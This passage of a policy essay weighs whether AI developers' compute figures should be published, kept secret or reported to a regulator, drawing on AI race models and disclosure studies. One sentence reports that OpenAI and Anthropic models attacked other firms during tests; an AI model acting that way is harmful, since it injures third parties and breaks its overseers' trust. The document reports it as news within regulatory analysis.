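As in the Armstrong model, a tiny cut in safety can win the whole prize. But if the rival sees the unsafe choice and copies it once in the next round, the two tie, and the player who cut safety first can expect less than the original 59:

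(7 × 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 50) × (1 − 0.9/9) = 54 units

The threat of copying can keep both players safe, but only if each can see what the other chose. Most compute tax filings would not reveal a developer's safety choices.

Every player in the experiment saw the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, and the groups differed only in the maximum risk. The results therefore show how people react to a rival they can already see, but not how disclosure changes their behavior. To test that, researchers would have to hide the rival's progress from some pairs.

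From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time. The rate was 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Players were no safer at 90 percent than at 60, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data. The findings about rivals come from a later search for other patterns, so they need confirmation.

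The strongest of these patterns is copying. Among players who had just made a safe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would, at those odds, choose it about 65 percent of the time. However, the pre-registered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs generally taking more risks than others, gives a ratio of only 1.3, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

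The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a chart by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but the paper gives no overall rate for those players. In their most detailed statistical model, the effect of a lead depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table converts that model's coefficients into the change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each extra step of lead.

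| Previous round | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26 percent |
| Only the rival unsafe | −8 percent |
| Only the player unsafe | +19 percent |
| Both unsafe | +23 percent |

Only the first row clearly supports the title, and its result is barely significant (p = 0.048). When the model leaves out each player's first-round choice, the result is no longer significant (p = 0.113). In the last two rows, players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. This may just be because people who like taking risks get ahead by taking them.

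Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as one way to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. But transparency could also spread that behaviour, since players in their study copied unsafe choices as well as safe ones.

The laboratory race also lacked the shared danger that worries people about AI. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so a player who was behind had no reason to fear the other's recklessness or to worry that its own would harm anyone else. Players also couldn't pay to make their companies faster, as real developers can by buying chips.

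### When published figures make rivals more alike

Denmark's competition authority wanted to help builders find cheaper concrete. The country's two largest producers had nearly identical list prices but gave large, secret discounts, so in October 1993 the authority decided to publish what customers at 18 plants actually paid. It identified each producer and usually published the figures about three months late.

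Average prices then rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 percent, according to Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*. They looked most closely at four plants supplying the area around Aarhus. At first, prices there varied by up to 30 percent around the average. By late 1995 they varied by only 2 to 4 percent, and the largest discounts had disappeared. The authority stopped publishing in 1996.

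Albaek and colleagues argue that publication made it easier for the producers to avoid competing on price. A secret discount can win customers until a rival notices, but a rival that reads about the discount in a government newsletter can match it sooner, leaving both with lower earnings. A building recovery seems a less likely explanation for the higher prices, because concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, the plants had plenty of spare capacity, and cement had become cheaper. The study's main weakness is that it has no prices from before 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of American railways that found higher freight rates after Congress made the railways disclose contract terms.

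This hurt concrete buyers, but a similar effect could make an AI race safer. If several developers want to slow down but each fears that the others would carry on, seeing each other's compute might lead them all to hold back, much as the concrete makers stopped undercutting each other. They would still have to trust each other on safety testing. They may also be more tempted to abandon the restraint than concrete makers, who have to face the same rivals next quarter, because the winner of a race to very powerful AI might never have to compete with the others again.

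The Danish prices rose much less around Copenhagen, where the authority had sampled only half of the plants, than around Aarhus, where it covered nearly the whole local market. A national compute tax would similarly miss training done abroad.

The evidence on greenhouse gases is better because it includes a comparison group. Since 2010, large American industrial sites have had to measure their emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), often for individual boilers and furnaces. The EPA published the first figures in January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these sites with similar ones in Canada, which had disclosed their emissions for years. After publication, emissions at the American sites fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian ones. Tomar found no significant fall while only the EPA could see the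 figures.

Several results suggest that companies were comparing themselves with their rivals' figures. The spread of emissions within each industry shrank by 20 to 31 percent. Sites that had emitted more than their peers per unit of output made larger cuts afterwards. Tomar could predict those cuts from the figures that were public at the time, but not from more recent figures that the companies could not yet see. Emissions per unit of output also fell by about 7 percent, although that estimate is less certain, so the companies do not seem to have simply produced less.

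Companies could see from the comparison how their emissions ranked, but they also needed a reason to want lower emissions. Tomar found larger cuts in states whose senators supported action on climate change, which suggests that companies feared future climate laws. AI developers generally want more compute, so the same kind of comparison would probably lead those with less to add more, rather than lead those with the most to cut back. Local opposition to data centres creates some pressure to have less, so a developer might be embarrassed to top a published list, but it could respond by building elsewhere.

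The emissions study resembles an AI race in that competitors examined each other's operations in detail and then changed their own. But it involved thousands of factories, and none could win a decisive prize by having the lowest emissions.

### Who gains when only some companies disclose

Between 2014 and 2017, European countries and Canada began requiring their oil, gas and mining companies to publish what they paid foreign governments for each project. Competitors based elsewhere did not have to. Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment*, found that the disclosing companies increased their payments by about 12 percent, which was the purpose of the rules. But their new investment fell by 28 percent relative to that of companies that did not disclose.

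The competitors increased their investment and took up much of the business, while the disclosing companies bid for fewer oil and gas licences in Africa and won fewer auctions. When a licence passed to a company that did not disclose, the average productivity of its wells fell by about 3.5 percentage points compared with licences that went to disclosing companies. Rauter blames this on the rules covering only some companies, not on disclosure itself. The French oil company Total made a similar complaint in 2020, when it asked American regulators to impose the same rules on its American competitors.

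A licence auction is more like an AI race than the concrete market is, because it has one winner. The disclosure rules also covered only some of the competitors, as they would if an American developer had to publish its compute and a Chinese rival did not. But the oil companies lost business mainly because activists and journalists could now criticise them for low payments, so they paid more and some projects stopped being profitable. Publishing compute figures would have this effect only if it exposed a developer to criticism that was similarly expensive to address.

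Company accounts can give rivals more useful information. European Union law requires private limited companies to publish full accounts, including their profits and a report on strategy and research, but countries can exempt smaller firms. The size limits differ, so the same industry has more disclosing firms in some countries than in others. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) used these differences to estimate the effect of disclosure in up to 26 countries. Requiring another 10 percent of an industry's firms to report was estimated to lower the share of firms introducing new products or methods by about 5 percent relative to the average.

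Total spending on innovation did not fall, because a few larger firms spent more while many smaller ones spent less. Breuer and colleagues think larger competitors learned from the accounts which small markets were profitable. In Germany, which began enforcing its disclosure rules in 2007, innovation fell most in markets with only one or two firms. But the rules themselves may partly explain the size of the shift towards large firms, because the largest had to publish accounts everywhere.

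A compute tax with a high threshold would work the opposite way, since only the largest developers would have to file. Rivals already know that the market for the most capable AI models is attractive, so the filings would hardly reveal that. A lower threshold might discourage small developers quietly working on something new. If some of them dropped out, the race would have fewer competitors, which lowers the risk in the Armstrong model when every developer knows the others' capabilities. But small developers are rarely close to the lead, so losing them would probably make little difference.

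### What AI developers have done

AI companies have sometimes changed their plans in response to competitors, but the best-known examples followed the release of a rival's model rather than the disclosure of its compute. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the *New York Times* reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. The report drew on an internal presentation, which is good evidence of what managers intended but weaker evidence of how much testing Google eventually cut.

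Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that his company would "pull up some releases". This is a first-hand statement that a rival's progress had changed OpenAI's schedule, though Altman had an obvious reason to make OpenAI sound quick. He did not say which releases he meant or whether they would get less testing. OpenAI released o3-mini a few days later, but it had announced in December that this model would come out around the end of January. DeepSeek's low compute figure was also in the news at the time, so people outside OpenAI cannot easily separate the figure's effect from that of R1's quality.

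The most direct claim about reduced testing is in the *Financial Times*. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given some testers days instead of months for safety testing, and linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. The report is stronger for drawing on eight people familiar with the company's testing, but they were anonymous, and it does not link the change to any particular news about a rival.

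The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, also allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had really changed, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. This is strong evidence that OpenAI thought its safety requirements should depend partly on what rivals did. But a competitor's tax return showing more chips would not have permitted an adjustment, because the provision applied only after the release of a dangerous system.

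Compute figures can also matter when no model is released. OpenAI's memo to its investors about Anthropic's capacity suggests that its managers expected investors to care which company had more compute. Published figures could therefore affect a race through funding before they affected any developer's safety tests. A developer that appeared to have less compute might struggle to raise money, or it might use the gap to persuade investors to pay for more chips.

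## Would developers distort or publish their own filings?

A developer that expects investors and rivals to react to its compute figures has a reason to control what they see. It could lie on its return, or arrange its business so that an honest return gives the wrong impression. It could also publish its return, because tax secrecy restricts officials, not taxpayers.

### Reasons to understate and to overstate

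A developer that understates its compute pays less tax whether or not anyone else sees the return. If rivals can see the return, understating may also hide a lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states often keep a technology secret because even showing that it works can attract competitors. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out.

Overstating its compute might help a developer persuade rivals that they cannot win, or investors that it can. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as examples of showing strength to deter a rival. A bomb test is hard to fake, but Khrushchev's claims about missiles were largely unfounded. The paper suggests that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly sharing its real capabilities instead.

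A developer could also mislead rivals without lying. If the tax applied to chips owned on 31 December, the developer could delay delivery of a large order until 2 January, or rent chips instead of buying them. Either would make it look smaller and reduce its tax bill. If a cloud company files the return, the developer has less control over the figures and would need that company's help to falsify them.

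Exaggeration costs money under a compute tax. At $0.10 per chip-hour, a developer that invented 100,000 chips and claimed to run them all year would owe an extra

100,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.10 ≈ $88 million

Economists call an action a signal if people take it partly to show others something about themselves. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) mentions two examples from earlier theories: talented workers who buy more education to impress employers, and established firms that keep prices low to discourage new competitors. Such signals are convincing when bluffing isn't worthwhile. A developer that has the chips owes the tax anyway, while a bluffer would pay tax on chips it doesn't have just to look strong.

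But $88 million in tax is not much of a deterrent. If reporting invented chips raised the value of a $1 trillion company by even 1 percent, its owners would gain $10 billion on paper. The threat of prosecution for a false return would probably deter more bluffers than the tax. These are inferences from how signals work in general, since there is no known research on compute tax payments as signals.

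Audits would make the figures more believable, but they would catch underreporting more reliably than exaggeration, because tax auditors look for unpaid tax and have little reason to question a company that pays too much. Outside estimates provide a rough check on exaggeration. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 went up to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so a claim of 3 million would have attracted suspicion, but a claim of 2 million might not have.

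### How publication could spread

A developer with a lot of compute might publish its real figures. Its competitors might then have to publish theirs, according to an argument known as unravelling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain why a seller would disclose what he knows. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even if he has no competitors.

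Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but not falsify it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he withholds data only if buyers will then rate the product at least as highly as they would if they knew the truth. Buyers therefore never underrate the product. Since rational buyers are also right on average, they must be right every time, so withholding gains the salesman nothing.

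In a made-up example, five developers have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of compute. Investors know these amounts but not which developer has which, and they value each developer that doesn't publish its filing as if it had the average compute of all those that don't.

| Strongest developer still silent | Value if it stays silent | Gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
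| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The developer with 5 units publishes because investors would otherwise value it at 3, the average for all five developers. The remaining four then average 2.5, so the developer with 4 units publishes too. This continues until only the weakest developer is silent, and everyone knows how many units it has.

A compute tax could help start this process even if the tax authority kept every return secret. Developers can already announce how many chips they have, but investors may not believe them. A copy of a filed return, with proof of payment, would be more convincing. The tax would also make silence harder to excuse, because everyone would know that a large developer had a return it could show. This matters because Milgrom's result depends on buyers being able to tell when the salesman is withholding information.

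### When developers would stay silent

Grossman assumes that sellers lose almost nothing by telling buyers the truth. A developer might lose a good deal by publishing, for example if rivals respond by buying more chips. Suppose that loss is equivalent to 1.2 units in the example above. The developers with 5 and 4 units still publish, because they gain 2.0 and 1.5. The developer with 3 units would gain only 1.0, so it stays silent along with the two weaker ones. If the loss is above 2.0, nobody publishes.

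Unravelling also depends on the audience preferring high numbers. Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, find that some firms stay silent if they dislike risk and do not know what their audience wants, because silence makes their payoff less sensitive to the audience's preferences. A compute figure would have several audiences. Investors may welcome a large fleet, while people living near the data centres may object to it. A rival might give up or race harder, and the developer can't be sure which.

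Audiences may also be too trusting of developers that stay silent. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was less so. Their audience was not sceptical enough of silence unless it got repeated feedback. Professional investors may learn faster, especially if some developers publish every quarter, but a developer that had only recently fallen behind could benefit from silence for a while.

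If the audience can take in only a few facts, developers may publish the most flattering ones. Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which a salesman always reports the best observations when the buyer can absorb only a limited number. A developer with many older chips might publish its total electricity use, while one with fewer but newer chips might publish its computing power. Selective publishing would work less well on rivals, who have staff to study the details.

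### What a strong developer could lose

Grossman's seller always wants buyers to think highly of his product, but a developer may want to hide its strength from its rival. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues lets us calculate what developers would gain or lose from openness, although their paper compares only the risks of disaster.

Take two developers with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2. At that enmity, a developer gets nothing when its rival wins, so its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety when it wins. Under private information, a developer with capability x beats any weaker rival, which gives it a chance of x/2, and its safety is also x/2. Under public information its chance of winning is the same, but its safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible rivals gives

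private: x²/4

public: x²/4 if x is at most 1, and (x − 0.5)/2 if x is above 1

| Developer's capability | Expected payoff if private | Expected payoff if public |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Before they know their rival's capability, developers with capability above 1 prefer secrecy and the others are indifferent. When a developer with capability x wins, its lead averages x/2, the same as its safety under private information. But safety cannot exceed 1, so any lead beyond 1 adds no safety. Only developers with capability above 1 can have such a lead, so only they lose from openness.

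A developer may change its mind about openness once it learns how capable its rival is. A developer with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9 if capabilities are private. Against a rival at 0.5, openness would let it take full precautions and still win, raising its payoff from 0.9 to 1. Against a rival at 1.7, openness would cut its payoff to 0.1. It gains from openness only when the rival is below 0.9, half its own level. A developer confident of a big lead might therefore want everyone's figures published, while one that suspects a close race would not.

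These numbers compare a race where both capabilities are hidden with one where both are known. They do not show what happens when one developer publishes alone, but the model can be extended to that case. Suppose the strongest developer, at 2, proves its capability while its rival's remains hidden. Let k be the lowest performance it might choose. Any rival with a capability above k will cut its safety enough to have a chance, since it gets nothing if it loses. At k, the developer therefore beats only rivals weaker than k, which gives it an expected payoff of

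(k/2) × (2 − k)

This peaks at 0.5, when k is 1. The developer would have expected 1.00 if everyone had stayed silent, so publishing alone halves its payoff. At 1.8, the payoff falls from 0.81 to 0.405. In this bitter race, unravelling never starts, because even the strongest developer would lower its payoff by publishing first.

That conclusion depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities vary. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 0.5, the strongest developer expects a payoff of 0.33 if both capabilities are private and 0.50 if both are public, so it would welcome a law that published everyone's figures. The model also leaves out investors, who may give a developer money for more chips if it looks strong.

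### Hiding a breakthrough

Another reason for secrecy, from research on innovation races, is that a rival that doesn't know it is behind may waste time. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each firm can use an old technology straight away or first do research to find a new, faster one.

Suppose that, on average, a firm needs four years to finish with the old technology, or two years to find the new one and one more to finish with it. Each step has the same chance of finishing on any given day, however long it has already taken. If neither firm has the new technology, research is the faster route, taking three years instead of four. But if firm A has already found it, A will finish in about a year. If B continues its research, it has a one in three chance of finding the new technology before A finishes,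 and then an even chance of winning, or 17 percent overall. If B switches to the old technology, its chance is 20 percent. A therefore benefits if B doesn't know about the discovery and continues its research.

A could instead patent the discovery and charge B for a licence. Kim and Poggi find that, under some conditions, firms hide their discoveries when the prize is large and the law strongly protects prior users. That protection lets a firm keep using a technology it found independently even if a rival patents it. Without it, a firm that hid its discovery could lose the right to use it. A smaller prize can make firms more willing to patent and license.

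Inventors have two reasons to patent that don't apply to a developer deciding whether to publish its chip count: a rival might patent the invention first, and a patent can earn licence fees. With a very large prize at stake, the developer therefore has more reason to hide its count. But a total for chips or electricity reveals far less than a patent does, so a developer could publish its compute and still hide its breakthroughs. Filings for each training run would be riskier to publish, because an unusually small run followed by an excellent model would suggest a discovery.

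Kim and Poggi treat concealment as a loss because it slows innovation. Their model does not include disasters, so it cannot show whether a slower race would be safer.

### Would tax secrecy be enough?

Tax secrecy alone would probably not keep developers' total compute hidden. Developers need very large sums from investors, so a developer with more compute than investors believe would have a reason to prove it. It might show its returns only to investors who promised confidentiality, but such documents can become public, as OpenAI's investor memo and leaked accounts did. Congress could forbid developers to publish their own returns, but that would be hard to reconcile with listed companies' duty to inform their shareholders.

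Developers would probably still not publish everything. Some might stay silent because they were weak, but a developer in a close and bitter race might do so because it was strong. Rivals therefore could not assume that every silent company was weak, the way Grossman's buyers assume the worst about a silent seller. Developers would also have little reason to publish details of unfinished training runs, which investors don't need and rivals would most like to see.

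## Could developers report to a regulator in confidence instead?

Developers could report their compute to a public authority that may use the figures but not share them. Rivals would learn nothing directly, while the authority would know how the developers compared. The European Union's AI Act already does something similar by requiring developers to tell the European Commission about large training runs. Rivals would find those reports more useful than most compute tax returns.

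Confidential reporting would leave developers with private information, which is only sometimes safer in the race models. In the bitter race described earlier (an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2), the risk of disaster was 0.33 with private information and 0.42 with public information. In the milder race, keeping the information private would raise the risk by 11 percentage points.

A confidential filing also wouldn't change what developers know about each other today, so any gain over having no filing has to come from what the authority does with the figures.

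### What the authority could do with them

It could send its inspectors where the danger is greatest. Suppose it can hold back one race winner in four for further testing, and that the testing removes all the danger. In the bitter race with private information, a winner with capability x has a safety of x/2, so the weakest winners are the most dangerous. Let u be the winner's capability as a fraction of the maximum. The winner is below u only if both developers are, which has a probability of u², so the weakest quarter of winners are those with u below 0.5. Their share of the total risk of 0.33 is

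∫ (1 − u) × 2u du, from 0 to 0.5, = 0.25 − 0.083 ≈ 0.17

| Winners the authority tests | Remaining risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| The strongest quarter | 0.32 |
| A random quarter | 0.25 |
| The weakest quarter | 0.17 |

Testing the weakest quarter of winners works as well as testing half of all winners at random. Testing the strongest quarter achieves almost nothing, yet laws with compute thresholds concentrate on the largest developers. One reason to do so is that the largest AI models can probably do the most harm, whereas the race model treats every winner's AI as equally powerful. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability, and a developer that expected inspectors to catch its mistakes might cut more corners.

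The authority could also certify that everyone has slowed down. Some developers might be willing to pause if they knew their rivals had paused too, and an authority that saw every return could tell them whether this was so without disclosing any figures. How well this works depends on the monitoring lag, the time between a rival's action and when others can observe it. If returns were quarterly and due a month after the quarter ended, a developer that broke the limit on the first day would have four months before anyone noticed. At the growth rate estimated earlier, effective compute at the frontier rises about 2.4-fold in that time.

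A third possibility is for the authority to tell leaders privately when they are far ahead. In the bitter race, a developer at 1.2 with a rival at 0.1 would take full precautions if it knew the gap. But if the authority spoke only when the gap was wide, a developer that heard nothing would know that a rival was close, and close rivals drop their precautions.

### What AI laws already require

The European duty applies to any general-purpose AI (GPAI) model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the rule, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The notification must include an estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The estimate should be accurate to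 within 30 percent. It includes compute used to generate training data, even data the developer threw away, but leaves out failed experiments.

If developers are complying, the Commission should therefore hold estimates for recent closed models that no outsider has. Even if imprecise, these estimates would be valuable to a rival. In the earlier worked example, a figure with a typical error of 30 percent would remove about 31 percent of a developer's uncertainty about its rival's position, compared with 36 percent for an exact figure.

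The Commission must keep these figures confidential. *Article 78*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect business information, trade secrets and source code. But the Commission must publish and update a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, without revealing trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list yet.

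On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including by fining developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, describes private discussions with developers as the preferred first step.

American laws require less disclosure about compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for covered models at 10^26 operations but doesn't require developers to report a total. Developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that the law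 doesn't specify which facts about internal use a summary must contain. SB 53 exempts the incident reports and summaries from California's public records law.

Similarly, New York's RAISE Act directs incident reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers had to start registering in November, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

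The closest American equivalent to a confidential compute return never took effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from any company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second (about 100,000 H100 chips at their nominal speed). The proposal relied on a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked, and no final version is known.

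| Law | What developers report | Who receives it | What becomes public | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute estimate and method for models of at least 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | List of systemic-risk models | Enforceable since August |
| California's SB 53 | Incidents and summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | Safety policies and facts about released models | In force |
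| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents and registration details | Department of Financial Services | Safety policies | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Proposed US compute rule | Planned large training runs and clusters | Commerce Department | No routine publication | Never known to be final |

The US government now relies on voluntary testing of models before release. Senator Mark Warner wants to make testing compulsory, and two bills he introduced in July treat models and data centres in opposite ways. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model, including its parameters, at least 21 days before release. The public would see only that the model was on a register.

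His data centre bill would instead have federal agencies publish yearly electricity and water figures for any site with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, enough for about 17,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. Operators of new sites would have to file estimates at least 180 days before opening. The bill would also override any contract that kept the required facts secret. King & Spalding expect neither bill to pass in its current form this session.

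### How confidential figures could get out

A public list can do as much harm in a race as exact figures. Suppose that in the bitter race the authority names every developer with a capability above 1, the halfway point. Two developers on the list now know that neither is weak. Each can no longer count on beating a weak rival with a careful system, so it chooses a safety of (x − 1)/2 instead of x/2. The average risk for such a pair rises from 0.17 to 0.67, the same as if each knew the other's capability.

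Europe's list would not have this effect, because its threshold is too low. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as the threshold, and a cluster of 20,000 chips like the one in the first section's example would pass it in about two weeks. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The outdated threshold gives safety officials more models to look at than they need, but it also means that a place on the list reveals almost nothing about who is ahead. If the Commission raised the threshold to catch only the leaders, rivals would learn much more from the list.

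Inspections can also give rivals information. In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies over their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but by October two were named in the headline of *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, on the Swiss financial news site cash.ch. The headline revealed little, since both companies had already admitted that their models had attacked other firms during tests. A visit prompted by a compute filing would reveal more. If inspectors concentrated on weak developers, as the calculation above suggests they should, rivals could infer from a visit that a developer was weak. The authority could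 disguise its reasons by adding some random inspections, but it would then use its staff less efficiently.

A dispute between the European Commission and one developer might expose another developer's documents. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer facing a fine can ask to see the file on its case. The developer gets a version without business secrets. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file, but they must not tell their client what the secret parts contain. The Commission may withhold a document even from them in exceptional cases.

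Those outsiders may later take jobs in the industry. The regulation does not forbid this, but anyone who joins the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it must tell the Commission, give up access to the file and continue to keep its secrets. European officials also remain bound by professional secrecy after they leave. But someone who knows that a rival's next training run is twice as large as expected can give a new employer better advice without mentioning the figure. A waiting period before such jobs would help protect compute figures, which go out of date quickly, but would do less to protect knowledge of how a developer trains its models.

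Confidential filings can also be stolen. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC later charged traders with profiting from company results stolen before publication. An AI regulator's files could be worth far more, because the European regulation lets the Commission demand access to source code and model parameters during an evaluation. A thief who obtained those would have little need for the compute figures. An authority that only wanted compute totals could limit the damage by collecting nothing else.

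So far, developers seem willing to tell the European authorities some things before they tell the public. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of this summer's incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. This is encouraging, though each company was about to publish the news anyway.

### Could a tax office pass the figures on?

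An American tax office could not simply send compute tax returns to a safety regulator. Section 6103 restricts disclosure to other agencies as well as to the public, and none of the exceptions described earlier was written for AI safety. Congress would have to add an exception, which could limit the regulator to certain figures and forbid it to share them. A developer could also consent to the transfer, but developers with something to hide would be the least likely to agree.

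Sharing tax returns with the regulator would let it compare what a developer told each office. But if a large return could prompt a safety inspection, developers would have a second reason, besides lowering their tax bills, to understate their compute. The government might then lose revenue as well as accurate figures.

One way to reduce this problem is to have a separate agency collect the reports, as aviation does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review commissioned by the state's governor, mentions that NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots can therefore report a mistake to an agency that has no power over their licences. This works for sharing lessons that apply to all airlines, but an AI regulator would not learn from it which developer to inspect.

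A separate filing to the safety regulator would probably work better than having the tax office share returns. The regulator needs to know about training runs, which a return for a tax on receipts or electricity would not cover, so the tax office would have little of use to share. Developers would have to fill in two forms, but large companies already file separately with many agencies.

### The case for publishing

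If only the regulator sees the figures, the public cannot tell whether it is doing its job. The regulator might overlook a dangerous developer because it was short of staff or too friendly with the industry. If it certified that everyone had slowed down, people could rely on that only as far as they trusted the regulator.

Confidentiality rules can also obstruct the regulator. A blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) argues that Article 78 is unbalanced, because companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence while officials must show that a disclosure is "strictly necessary". Article 78 does state that confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement, but courts have not yet settled how to reconcile the two for AI developers.

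Bommasani and colleagues think that disclosure should often be public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a technology's harms, and governments have limited resources. They point to the tobacco companies, which paid for public statements stressing uncertainty even though their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. They also expect publication to improve safety through competition. If everyone can see which developers test their systems properly, the others will face more scrutiny until they catch up.

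That is a good argument for publishing safety practices, but it applies less to compute. The report recommends more openness in five areas, including training data, security and testing before release, but the amount of compute a developer has is not one of them. A law could make everything on that list public and still keep compute filings secret.

Under a test that Bommasani and colleagues propose for commercial information, developers can publish facts their competitors already know with little or no harm to their competitive position. Developers can give more sensitive facts to the government at little risk, provided the government keeps them secure.

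Total compute mostly passes this test, because rivals can already estimate it fairly well. Publishing it would mainly help people who don't have a team of analysts. The compute used to train an unreleased model fails the test, because rivals don't know it and would like to.

Publishing how a developer divides its compute could also intensify a race. Charnock and colleagues warn that rivals might speed up their own work if they saw a developer moving a lot of compute to internal use, which can indicate that its AI systems are doing more of its research. They suggest publishing rough summaries where possible, and giving figures that could intensify a race only to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

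### Between secrecy and publication

Several designs would give rivals or the public something less than the exact current figures.

| Design | Race it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication after a delay | Bitter and decisive, where current figures are dangerous | Too slow to support a joint slowdown |
| Broad bands | Milder, where some openness helps | Two strong developers still learn that they are close |
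| Industry total | Close, with many developers | One developer can speed up unnoticed |
| Yes-or-no certificate | Developers would slow down if the others did | Everyone must trust the authority |
| Cryptographic proof | The same, but with no authority that all of them trust | It cannot detect chips left out of the count |

**Delay.** A rival can use an old figure only by guessing what has happened since. Take the earlier example, in which developer B's estimate of developer A's position has a variance of 0.25, and 0.09 of that comes from the size of A's training run. Suppose each year of delay adds 0.06 to the variance of B's estimate of A's current run. A figure three months old would then remove

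(0.09 − 0.015) / 0.25 = 30 percent

of B's uncertainty. A figure one year old would remove 12 percent, and one as old as those in Australia's tax list, about fifteen months, would remove 6 percent. Historians and legislators could still use it to check whether the regulator had acted sensibly. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay for another sensitive fact, which is how a developer's internal models are related to the ones it sells. Auditors and regulators would learn this first and the public somewhat later.

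The authority could report compute only in bands, for example that a training run used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If B's best guess was in the middle of that band, the report would remove about 13 percent of its uncertainty. If its guess was on a boundary, learning which side A was on would remove about 23 percent. Bands therefore hide some commercial detail, but they help less in a bitter race. The public list discussed above has two bands, and it made a pair of strong developers as dangerous as full publication would.

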